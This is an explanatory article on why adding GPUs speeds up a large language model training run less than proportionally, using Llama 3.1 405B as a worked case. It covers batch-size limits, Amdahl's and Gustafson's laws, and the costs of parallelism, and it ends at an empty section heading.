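# Why adding GPUs does not speed up an AI training run in proportion: communication, input-output and serial limits

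## What a training run does and what "ten times faster" means

A training run is the long computation that turns a neural network with random weights into a working model. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the network outputs. A large language model has billions of them, and a program adjusts them repeatedly during the run until the model predicts text well. Developers train these models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and connect thousands of these chips into a cluster so that the run ends within months.

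Using ten times as many GPUs usually makes the same training run faster, but less than ten times faster, because some of the work has to happen in a fixed order and GPUs take time to move data as well as to calculate with it. Forecasters who assume a proportional speed-up will expect new AI models too early.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test case because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives most of the figures needed for an estimate. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens of text using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. How long would the same run have taken on ten times as many GPUs, or 163,840?

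### One gradient step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama 3, a token averages a little under four characters of English. The network is a stack of layers, 126 of them in Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer mostly multiplies its input by large tables of weights, and its output becomes the input of the next layer.

Training proceeds in gradient steps, and each step uses one batch, a fixed number of tokens from the training text. In the forward pass, the program runs the batch through the layers from first to last, then compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. These numbers together are the gradient. In the update, the program uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly, and then the next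 batch begins. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch size for recent language models.

Much of this work can happen at the same time. The sequences of text in a batch do not depend on one another, so different GPUs can process different sequences and add up their gradients before the update. The steps, however, must run in order, because a gradient is valid only for the weights at which the program calculated it, and each update changes those weights. Using more GPUs to process more sequences per step can make each gradient more precise, but the program still has to calculate a new one after every update.

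A developer could let some GPUs continue with outdated weights instead of waiting for the update, but that would be a different algorithm, and the model might learn less from each token. Meta trained Llama 3 synchronously, meaning all the GPUs finished each step before any started the next.

Each step also contains a shorter chain of the same sort. Layer 80 cannot start on a piece of text until layer 79 has finished with it, and the backward pass has the same constraint in the other direction. For Llama 3.1 405B, each step therefore requires 252 passes through a layer, one after another.

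### Two formulas for the length of a run

The first formula gives the training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) in the run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per weight needed to train on each token. In the forward pass, each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass requires another 4, because each layer involves two calculations of that size, one to find how the error depends on the layer's weights and another to find how it depends on the layer's input, which is used in the calculations for the layer below. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this in full, as a chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind by Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025).

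For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports. The formula leaves out attention, the part of each layer that compares tokens with one another. By the chapter's rule of thumb, the omission is about 6% at 8,192 tokens, the sequence length Meta used for most of the run. At 131,072 tokens, attention would take as much computation as everything else combined, but Meta used such long sequences only at the end of the run.

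The second formula gives the wall-clock time, the time that the run takes by the calendar:

wall-clock time = number of steps × time per step

The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. For most of its run, Meta used batches of 16 million tokens (more precisely 16.8 million, from 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens). Using that batch size throughout would have taken 0.93 million steps. The actual number was about 1.1 million because Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens for stability, soon went to 8 million, and reached 16 million only after 2.87 trillion tokens. Assuming a constant batch size is good enough for comparing clusters.

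The time per step depends on how fast the GPUs actually calculate. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Nvidia advertises twice that, but *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out that the higher number applies only to matrices in which a regular pattern of entries is zero. Using it here would give a training time half as long as it should be. No training run reaches the peak. The share of the peak that goes into the model's own forward and backward calculations is called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Repeating calculations to save memory doesn't count towards it. Meta reports an MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of the run and the number of GPUs.

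At 40% utilisation, 16,384 GPUs together deliver about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing the training compute by this rate gives 5.85 million seconds, or 68 days, which is about 6.3 seconds for each of the 0.93 million steps. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, treats this relation as the basic equation for the compute that training requires. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the actual run at around two months, so the estimate is roughly right, even though it ignores interruptions. A single H100 at the same utilisation would have needed about 3,000 years.

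### Fewer steps or shorter steps

Since wall-clock time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, extra GPUs can shorten the run in only two ways.

A developer can give the new GPUs more text to process in each step. With ten times the GPUs and a batch ten times as large, every GPU has as much to do as before, so a step takes as long as before, but the run gets through the 15.6 trillion tokens in a tenth of the steps. Or the developer can keep the batch as it is and divide the same work among more GPUs, in which case the number of steps stays the same and each step gets shorter. If everything went perfectly, the two methods would give the same result:

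| | 16,384 GPUs | 163,840 GPUs, larger batch | 163,840 GPUs, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 16.8 million | 168 million | 16.8 million |
| Number of steps | 0.93 million | 0.093 million | 0.93 million |
| Time per step | 6.3 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 0.63 seconds |
| Wall-clock time | 68 days | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| GPU-hours | 27 million | 27 million | 27 million |

So about 7 days is the ideal, and every real estimate will be longer. Combining a batch 2.5 times as large with steps a quarter as long would also make the run ten times faster. The GPU-hours in the last row are a useful check on claims about speed, because a perfectly proportional speed-up leaves the total unchanged. If the larger cluster uses more GPU-hours for the same model, some of the additional hardware was wasted.

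Larger batches reduce the number of steps in proportion only up to the critical batch size, beyond which the model learns less from each additional token in the batch. The 168-million-token batch in the table is almost three times the top of Hugging Face's usual range. Shortening each step also gives a less than proportional speed-up, because a GPU with a tenth of the calculation to do still has more than a tenth of the data to move and more than a tenth of the waiting, so its utilisation falls.

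A training run has three kinds of data traffic, which engineers call IO (input and output). Inside each GPU, weights and intermediate results move between the memory and the processor, at up to 3.35 terabytes per second on an H100. Between GPUs, partial results and gradients move over cables and switches. The network that joined Meta's servers carried 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, about a sixty-seventh of the H100's memory rate. Training text moves from storage to the cluster, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state used to restart it after a failure, move from the cluster to storage. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 terabytes per second for the whole cluster, which is less than the peak memory rate of a single H100, but the run needs storage far less often than memory.

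### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Computer scientists had this argument long before anyone trained a language model. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that a job speeds up only as far as its stubborn part allows. Suppose that a share s of the time on the original machine gains nothing from additional processors, while the rest divides perfectly. With N times as many processors,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

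If s is 5%, ten times as many processors make the job 6.9 times faster, and a hundred times as many make it 16.8 times faster. The speedup stays below 20 times however many processors are added, because that 5% of the original running time always remains.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each 6.3-second step in Meta's run was a delay of fixed length. On ten times as many GPUs, the run would then take 9.8 days instead of 6.8, and no cluster of any size could finish it in less than 3.4 days at that batch size. These estimates may be too low, because Amdahl's formula holds the fixed part constant, and some kinds of communication take longer as GPUs are added. In another respect they are too high, because a developer can also raise the batch size. That changes the job itself, but the run then has fewer steps and so fewer fixed delays.

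By the 1980s many engineers took Amdahl's argument as proof that machines with very many processors were hardly worth building. In 1988 John Gustafson answered them in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* with timing results from a 1,024-processor system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. He argued that people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, rather than the old one. If a 1,024-processor machine spends 5% of its time on serial work, a single processor would need about 973 times as long for the same enlarged job. Amdahl's formula with the same 5% gives a speed-up of less than 20. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that Gustafson credited the formula behind the 973 figure to his colleague Edwin Barsis.

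Much of the gap between the two results arises because the 5% serial share is measured on different machines. Amdahl's formula uses the share of running time on one processor, while Gustafson's uses the share on the large machine. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives an example with ten processors that spend 60% of their time on serial work. With a serial share of 0.6, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.6 and Gustafson's gives 4.6. But if the ten-processor run takes one unit of time, one processor would need 0.6 units for the serial work and 4 for the rest. Its serial share is therefore only 13%, and with that figure Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. You can't infer much from a claim that a training system is "95% parallel" unless you know how many GPUs it was running on when that share was measured.

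Strong scaling means using more GPUs to finish a job of fixed size sooner, and Amdahl's law applies to it directly. Weak scaling means increasing the size of the job with the number of GPUs to do more work in the same time, which is the case Gustafson's law covers. Usage varies, and Austin and colleagues call it strong scaling whenever throughput rises in proportion to the number of chips. But throughput can rise tenfold because the batch is ten times larger, whether or not the model learns ten times as fast. Good weak scaling results don't show that a developer could have trained last year's model in a tenth of the time.

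Even for the larger job, Gustafson's reply fits AI training imperfectly. HPCwire points out that it assumes the serial part stays about the same size as the problem grows, but the serial part of a training run grows too. Meta's own experiments on smaller models suggest that the best number of training tokens rises roughly as the 0.53 power of the training compute. By that rule, a run with ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 3.4 times as many tokens. To finish it in the same 68 days on ten times the GPUs, Meta would have to fit in 3.4 times as many steps at 1.9 seconds each, probably with more layers per step, or raise the batch to about 57 million tokens. A factor of 3.4 is much easier to achieve than the factor of ten needed to train the original model in a week.

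## How far larger batches can replace steps

With ten times as many GPUs, a developer can put ten times as much text into each step and hope to need a tenth of the steps. The actual reduction depends on how noisy the gradient is.

### Why a larger batch helps, and why it stops helping

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The ideal gradient would show how each weight affects the average loss over all the text the model could learn from. Calculating it before every update would take far too long, so the program estimates it by averaging over one batch. A different batch would give a somewhat different estimate, much as two polls of the same voters differ.

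The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the batch size halves the error. When the batch is small, most of each update is noise. The model still improves because the noise partly cancels over many updates, but ten such updates achieve little more than one update based on all ten batches together. In this range, increasing the batch size therefore reduces the number of steps needed almost in proportion.

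When batches are very large, any two give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation but barely changes the update. Moving the weights further in each step doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient describes the slope of the loss only near the current weights. If the step is too long, the slope changes along the way and the loss can go up.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this picture into a formula. Suppose the program subtracts ε times the batch's gradient from the weights, where ε is the learning rate. For a small step, the expected change in the loss is approximately

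change in loss = −ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) / B)

Here G is the true gradient, H describes how the loss curves, Σ describes how much the gradient varies from one example to another, and B is the batch size. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the part of the gain that curvature takes back, and noise makes it larger, though less so as B grows. With the value of ε that reduces the loss most,

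improvement per step = (improvement without noise) / (1 + B_noise / B)

where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. This quantity is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which a step achieves half as much as a step with no noise at all.

### The trade-off between steps and tokens

If each step achieves only a fraction 1 / (1 + B_noise / B) of what a noiseless step would, the run needs more steps by the inverse of that fraction. The noise scale changes during training, so the formula for a whole run uses a single averaged value, the critical batch size B_crit:

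steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

S_min is the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch. Multiplying both sides by the batch size gives the number of tokens:

tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min, the number of tokens the run would need with a very small batch, equals S_min × B_crit. Both formulas compare runs that reach the same loss and so produce equally good models.

| Batch size | Steps | Tokens |
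|---|---|---|
| B_crit / 100 | 101 × S_min | 1.01 × D_min |
| B_crit / 10 | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × D_min |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × D_min |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × D_min |

Suppose the hardware scales perfectly, so that ten times the GPUs process ten times the batch in the same time per step. A run that starts at a tenth of B_crit then goes from 11 × S_min steps to 2 × S_min, so it finishes 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times the tokens. A run that starts at B_crit finishes only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times the tokens. In both cases the speed-up multiplied by the increase in tokens is ten. The GPUs are fully busy, but part of their work only slightly improves a gradient that is already good.

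The formula for steps is Amdahl's law, with S_min as the part of the run that additional GPUs can't remove. If a run starts at batch size B, S_min makes up B / (B + B_crit) of its original steps. For a run that starts at B_crit, that share is one half, so no larger batch can make it more than twice as fast.

The derivation covers one step at a time, uses the simplest update rule and assumes the best learning rate for each batch size. Real training violates these assumptions, so McCandlish and colleagues tested the result on image classifiers, a small language model and game-playing agents, training with many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. The trade-off curve fitted most of the runs well. The critical batch size ranged from about 200 images for a classifier of handwritten digits to an estimated 8 million or more game frames for an agent playing the five-a-side version of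 the video game Dota 2. For the language model it was about 700 tokens early in training and 100,000 over the whole run.

The critical batch size rises during training because the gradient shrinks as the model improves, while its variation between examples stays roughly the same. Late in a run, the noise is therefore larger relative to the gradient, so a large batch is more useful for averaging it out.

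### How researchers measure the critical batch size

The direct way to find the critical batch size is to train the same model to the same loss with many different batch sizes, count the steps, and fit the trade-off curve. This takes a lot of compute because each batch size needs its own run. McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating the noise scale from the gradients of a single run instead. In their experiments, this estimate predicted the critical batch size to the right order of magnitude.

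The shortcut of estimating the critical batch size from the noise scale has not held up well for newer language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more direct measurements on two OLMo models, whose weights and training data are public. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it didn't follow the trend in the measurements. A critical batch size inferred from the noise scale alone therefore deserves little weight.

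Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, used the direct method on models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers normally lower the learning rate on a schedule, which requires knowing the length of the run in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights. This gave similar results to a normal schedule and let them stop whenever a model reached the target loss.

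The researchers then separated the effects of model size and training data, which usually grow together. With the training text fixed at about 3 billion tokens, larger models had almost the same critical batch size, which rose only as the 0.087 power of the parameter count. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, more training tokens raised it substantially, roughly as the 0.47 power of the token count. Theory explains part of this difference. As a network gets wider, its learning curve approaches a limit that doesn't depend on width, so the useful batch size stops depending on width too. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a bigger model will train efficiently with a bigger batch unless it also trains on more text.

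### One law with two constants, and two definitions

Zhang's law is quoted both as 17.75 × tokens^0.47 and as 22.91 × tokens^0.47, which are the same law in different units. The paper gives 22.91 and labels the data size as billions of tokens. But the formula reproduces the forecasts in the paper's table, to within about 3%, only if the data size is in millions of tokens and the batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. Converting both to tokens changes 22.91 to 17.75, so 17.75 is the right constant for plain token counts.

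*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes this mistake. It uses 22.91 with plain tokens, which makes the critical batch size 29% too large. The paper then subtracts 20% as a safety margin and rounds the result down to a power of two, but the error in units uses up the whole 20%.

The definitions of critical batch size also differ. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than it would with a small batch, while McCandlish and colleagues use 100%. Putting 20% into the token formula gives B = B_crit / 5, so Zhang's figures must be multiplied by about five before they are used in the formulas above. For a run of 100 billion tokens, Zhang's definition gives a critical batch size of 2.6 million tokens and McCandlish's gives about 13 million, and the two figures are consistent with each other.

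Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used the 100% definition, B_crit = D_min / S_min, which makes their law the most convenient one here. Working at the chip company Cerebras, they trained around 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. For each batch size they trained on several different amounts of text, fitted a curve of loss against tokens, and read off how many tokens that batch size needed to reach a given loss. This let them use a normal, declining learning rate. With the batch size converted from 2,048-token sequences to tokens, their law is

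B_crit ≈ 96 × D_min^0.462

Training on ten times as many tokens raises the critical batch size about 2.9 times, so the minimum number of steps still rises about 3.5 times.

Bergsma and colleagues also treated 22.91 as a constant for plain tokens when they compared the two laws. The measurements agree better than that comparison suggests. For Zhang's largest model, the fitted minimums are 3,897 steps and about 22 billion tokens (D_min), and dividing the tokens by the steps gives a critical batch size of 5.7 million tokens. Bergsma's law gives 5.8 million for the same D_min. The two groups' results agree despite different training text, sequence lengths and learning-rate schedules, so the finding that critical batch size grows at roughly the square root of the token count looks reliable within the range they tested.

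### Whether the growth continues

Merrill and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it continues in much longer runs. They restarted training from each of several OLMo checkpoints with different batch sizes. After 2 billion more tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was at most 0.01 higher than that of any smaller one. This measures the largest usable batch size at one point in training, whereas Zhang's and Bergsma's laws describe a whole run.

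In both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, the tolerable batch size began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens (16.8 million tokens in total). By coincidence, Meta used the same batch size for most of the Llama run. Measurements on the larger model ran to roughly 2 trillion tokens, well beyond the runs behind Bergsma's law. If the levelling-off is real, the growth described by the square-root law should eventually flatten too.

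However, the 16.8 million figure can't be used as B_crit in the formulas. It is the batch size at which the loss begins to get noticeably worse, whereas a run at B_crit already needs twice the minimum number of tokens. B_crit is probably several times higher, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, dispute the trade-off formula itself. They studied a schedule, now used by many developers, that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. According to the formula, a smaller batch always needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. In the constant phase of their runs, with models of up to 1 billion parameters, this was true only at first. The loss curves then crossed, and larger batches needed fewer tokens to reach lower losses. Zhou and colleagues propose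 a different formula, in which the most token-efficient batch size rises as the loss falls.

But Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size in their fitting runs, while McCandlish's formula assumes that the developer tunes it for each one. At a given learning rate, a small batch leaves more noise in the weights than a large one, and lowering the rate would remove some of it. The curves may therefore cross partly because the learning rate suited the larger batches. If Zhou and colleagues are right anyway, large batches late in training need less computation than the formula implies, and the estimates below are too pessimistic.

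### Ten times the batch for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's run used 15.6 trillion tokens at a batch size of 16.8 million, but Bergsma's law takes D_min as its input rather than the number of tokens used. Solving the law and the token formula together gives a D_min of about 13.6 trillion tokens and a B_crit of about 113 million. Meta's batch was therefore about 15% of B_crit, and S_min is about 120,000 steps, compared with the 930,000 that the run needs at a constant batch size.

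A batch of 168 million tokens would be about 1.5 times B_crit, so the run would take about 200,000 steps instead of the ideal 93,000. With perfect hardware, ten times the GPUs would make the run 4.6 times faster, finishing it in about 15 days rather than 6.8. It would also use 34 trillion tokens and 58 million GPU-hours, more than twice the original amount of each. The formulas assume that the additional text is fresh, so Meta would have to find another 18 trillion tokens of similar quality. If steps still took 6.3 seconds, the run would take 8.8 days even with an unlimited batch and cluster.

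This is a long extrapolation. Bergsma and colleagues tried six or more batch sizes only on runs of up to about 140 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of the D_min for Llama. Their largest model had 3.3 billion parameters, although that matters less if the critical batch size is independent of model size. The exponent is also uncertain. When they refitted the law to all their runs, rather than only the smaller ones, they got an exponent between 0.49 and 0.53, which would raise B_crit for Llama somewhat.

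The estimate turns out not to be very sensitive to these differences, provided the critical batch size keeps growing:

| Source of B_crit | B_crit (tokens) | Speed-up from ten times the batch | Increase in tokens | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill's plateau, taken as B_crit | 17 million | 1.8 times | 5.5 times | 37 days |
| Merrill's plateau, taken as B_crit / 5 | 84 million | 4.0 times | 2.5 times | 17 days |
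| Bergsma's law | 113 million | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | 15 days |
| Zhang's law, multiplied by five | 133 million | 5.0 times | 2.0 times | 14 days |
| No limit | unlimited | 10 times | none | 6.8 days |

The first row is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a much larger loss of efficiency than occurs at Merrill's plateau. A speed-up of four to five times is a reasonable estimate for this method on perfect hardware.

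A developer with ten times the GPUs could do better by enlarging the batch less than tenfold. Under Bergsma's law, a batch 2.5 times as large, or 42 million tokens, needs only about 19% more training tokens. Each GPU would then have a quarter of the work per step, and if each step also took a quarter of the time, the run would be 8.4 times faster. Whether steps can get that much shorter depends on the hardware.

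### Growing the batch during the run

Since a model tolerates larger batches later in training, a developer can start with a small batch and increase it. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the best batch size at any moment is proportional to the square root of the noise scale. They also calculated that varying the batch size this way usually gives only a modest gain over a well-chosen constant batch. For a classifier of house-number images, they predicted a gain of about 4%. Their experiments showed a somewhat larger gain, which they couldn't fully explain.

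Merrill and colleagues tested increasing the batch size during training on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They trained it on 608 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. They started with a batch of 4 million tokens, doubled it after 168 billion tokens, and doubled it again after 503 billion. The run took 43% fewer steps than one that kept the batch at 4 million tokens, and its final loss was slightly lower, at 2.543 compared with 2.549.

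The 43% is relative to a small constant batch, so it doesn't contradict the predicted 4%. A third run, which used the largest batch (16.8 million tokens) from the start, saved 75% of the steps and finished at a loss of 2.551. All three losses lie within 0.01 of one another, a difference the same researchers treated as negligible when measuring the critical batch size. On question-answering tasks, the small constant batch did best, followed by the growing batch and then the large constant batch. So growing the batch seems to be a safe way to reach a large batch size, but the experiment doesn't show that it raises the limit.

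Zhou and colleagues also report lower loss with a growing batch, using the Qwen3 model designs. They raised the batch from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens at intervals of 125 billion tokens, and compared this with a constant 4 million. The lower loss is evidence of better learning per token, but over the first 500 billion tokens the growing schedule requires more steps than the constant one, about 140,000 compared with 125,000.

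A faster Llama run would have to increase its batch size much sooner than Meta did. Meta kept the batch at about 8 million tokens until it had processed 2.87 trillion tokens, which took roughly 340,000 steps, more than the 200,000 estimated for the whole accelerated run. Merrill's measurements suggest Meta was cautious, since the smaller OLMo model could handle batches of 16.8 million tokens after training on about 500 billion, but they don't support an early jump to 168 million.

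### Other optimisers and smaller models

The optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into an update, can affect how useful a large batch is. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the size of the update separately for each weight. Adam also uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. When Zhang and colleagues switched momentum off, training with small batches slowed only a little, but the slowdown grew with batch size.

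The developers of LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches, cut the training time of BERT, an early language model, from three days to 76 minutes. They used batches of about 4 million tokens, where the original had mostly used 65,000. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that B_crit for a run of that length was about 12 million tokens, so the larger batch was still below the limit. LAMB's developers saw no further speed-up when they went from about 8 million to 16.8 million tokens. LAMB may mainly have made large batches stable rather than raising the limit, and current training methods achieve that stability in other ways.

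Second-order optimisers such as Shampoo use information about the curvature of the loss, which should in principle let each step go further once the noise is low. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole. The language-model measurements in this section come from Adam and AdamW, so a developer using Shampoo or Muon would need new measurements before relying on the same B_crit. A fair test would compare the number of steps each optimiser needs to reach the same loss at several batch sizes, with the learning rate tuned in every case, because a gain at one ordinary batch size could simply mean that the optimiser learns faster at all of them.

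A developer who needs a model of a certain quality, but not a certain size, can train a smaller model on more tokens. The smaller model needs the extra tokens to reach the same loss, and they raise the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 21 billion tokens offered a better combination of loss, compute and time than models of 610 million trained on 12 billion. In measuring time, they assumed that each step takes twice as long for a model twice as large. If a developer could spread each step over enough GPUs to cancel that difference, the larger model would finish sooner because it needs fewer steps.

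## Dividing one step among many GPUs

A developer who doesn't want a larger batch can finish sooner by dividing the same 2,048 sequences among more GPUs, which makes each step shorter. Large models must be split among GPUs anyway, because their weights don't fit on one. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's article, matches each way of dividing a step to one dimension of the work. Data parallelism divides the batch, tensor parallelism the weight matrices, and pipeline parallelism the stack of layers. Expert parallelism applies only to models whose layers contain several specialised sub-networks, and puts those sub-networks on different GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete, because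 a developer can divide a single matrix multiplication only along the batch or along the rows or columns of the weight matrix, and any further division means giving different multiplications to different GPUs.

### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own share of the sequences, and the copies sum their gradients before the update. They compute this sum through an all-reduce, an exchange in which each participant contributes a partial result and receives the total.

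The minimum traffic follows from counting messages. Suppose N GPUs each hold a partial value for the gradient of one weight, and each message carries one word (a single number), the sum so far. Before any GPU can hold the total, each of the other N − 1 must have sent its contribution onwards, which takes at least N − 1 messages. At that point only one GPU has the total, and the remaining N − 1 each need at least one more message. That makes 2(N − 1) messages, shared among N GPUs:

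words received per GPU for each value = 2(N − 1) / N

This is 1.75 for 8 GPUs and 1.98 for 128, and it never quite reaches 2.

A common method achieves this minimum in two stages. First, in a reduce-scatter, each GPU sums the partial results for a different 1/N of the values. Then, in an all-gather, each GPU sends its totals to the others. In each stage, a GPU receives (N − 1)/N words per value. Some network switches can add the partial results themselves, which roughly halves the GPUs' traffic.

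So each copy of the model receives about two numbers per weight in every step, regardless of how many copies there are or how much text they process. Going from 128 copies to 1,280 barely changes that amount. But if the batch size is fixed, each copy does only a tenth of the calculation, so the ratio of traffic to calculation is ten times as high.

### Sharding the weights

Plain data parallelism uses a lot of memory because every GPU stores all the weights and the optimiser's data about each one. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) gives each of N GPUs one Nth of every layer's weights. Before calculating a layer, the GPUs all-gather its full weights, and afterwards they discard the parts that belong to other GPUs.

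FSDP moves 50% more data than plain data parallelism, according to *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post based on a lecture by the engineer Horace He. Each GPU receives the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients brings a third value per weight, while plain data parallelism needs only two. The post still calls FSDP the default choice. A GPU can fetch a layer's weights while it is still calculating the previous layer, because the weights don't depend on that layer's results. The transfer adds no time as long as the calculation takes longer.

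FSDP also needs at least one whole sequence per GPU, because attention is hard to split. With a batch of 10 million tokens and sequences of 10,000 tokens, as in the post's example, FSDP alone can use no more than 1,000 GPUs. Llama's 2,048 sequences could occupy at most 2,048 GPUs, an eighth of the number Meta had.

### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, several GPUs process the same tokens in the same layer. Each GPU holds a slice of the layer's weight matrices and calculates a partial output. The GPUs then add these partial outputs together in an all-reduce, which must finish before the next calculation can start.

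*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta's engineers describe how they divided the run, reports that both the attention part and the feed-forward part of every layer need this exchange. The GPUs exchange activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, so the volume depends on the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations consist of 16,384 numbers per token.

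If the developer slices the matrices along only one side, adding GPUs shrinks each GPU's share of the calculation, but each still receives up to two words per activation value. Slicing along both sides, so that each GPU holds one block of a grid, is better for large groups. Each GPU's traffic then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of GPUs, so using four times as many GPUs cuts the traffic per GPU to a half and the calculation per GPU to a quarter.

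Developers usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are much faster than the network between servers. Meta's servers have eight GPUs. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the paper on the 180-billion-parameter open model Falcon-180B, reports that servers with only four GPUs gave lower throughput because they allowed less tensor parallelism. But more tensor parallelism doesn't always raise throughput. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues gained roughly 10% by going from 8-way to 4-way, which requires enough memory to hold the larger slices.

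### Pipeline parallelism and its idle time

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs, which form the stages of a pipeline. Each stage sends only activations to the next stage and the matching gradients back to the previous one. Keeping all the stages busy is difficult. If a model copy's whole share of the batch moved through 16 stages at once, only one stage would work at a time, and the GPUs would be idle 94% of the time on average.

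Developers therefore cut the share into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With P stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits for P − 1 turns before the first microbatch arrives, and then works for m turns. The backward pass is the same in reverse. The idle share of the time, called the pipeline bubble, is

bubble = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, the GPUs are idle 48% of the time if the batch is split into 16 microbatches, and 19% of the time if it is split into 64. They can't use the idle time to start the next batch, because that batch needs the updated weights. A microbatch normally contains at least one sequence, so having more microbatches requires more sequences per copy of the model. Smaller microbatches also make each GPU read its weights from memory more often.

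An interleaved schedule shrinks the bubble by giving each GPU several separate blocks of layers. With 12 layers on three GPUs, for example, the first GPU might hold layers 1, 2, 7 and 8 instead of layers 1 to 4. Each microbatch then goes round the pipeline twice, and the last GPU gets its first work after half the wait. With i blocks per GPU, and at least as many microbatches as stages,

bubble = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + i × m)

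Eight blocks per GPU would reduce the 48% to 10%. Traffic between stages increases about i times, but this is usually worthwhile because that traffic is small. Deepak Narayanan, who helped develop the schedule, found that it raised throughput a lot at small batch sizes and less at large ones when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 96 GPUs. The formula implies this pattern, since a large m leaves little idle time to remove.

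Zero-bubble schedules split the backward pass into two halves. A GPU first calculates the gradient of the layer's input, which is all the previous stage is waiting for, and leaves the gradient of the weights until it would otherwise be idle. The ZB-H2 version removes the bubble completely, but it needs at least 2P − 1 microbatches, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put its memory use at about twice that of an interleaved schedule. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024), Qi and colleagues say that three microbatches per stage are typically enough for their methods. They also describe ZB-V, which needs no more memory than an ordinary schedule and eliminates the bubble if the forward pass and each half of the backward pass take equally long.

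### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models contain specialised sub-networks called experts. In each layer, a small router chooses one or a few experts for each token. The token's activations travel to the GPU that holds each chosen expert, and if the router chose several, the model combines their results.

The total traffic soon stops growing as the experts spread over more GPUs. A token goes to one expert per layer whether the experts occupy 8 GPUs or 80, but with 80 its expert is less likely to be on the same GPU. Going from 8 to 80 raises the total by 13%. These transfers can also replace separate pipeline transfers, because a token that has to change GPU for its next expert can move to the next pipeline stage at the same time.

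That calculation assumes one expert per token and an even spread of tokens. Routers can distribute tokens very unevenly, and the other GPUs then wait for the GPU with the busiest expert. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* describes an alternative in which each expert picks its own quota of tokens. This evens out the load, but whether an expert takes a token can depend on later words in the text, which don't exist yet when the trained model is generating text.

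### Why developers combine the methods

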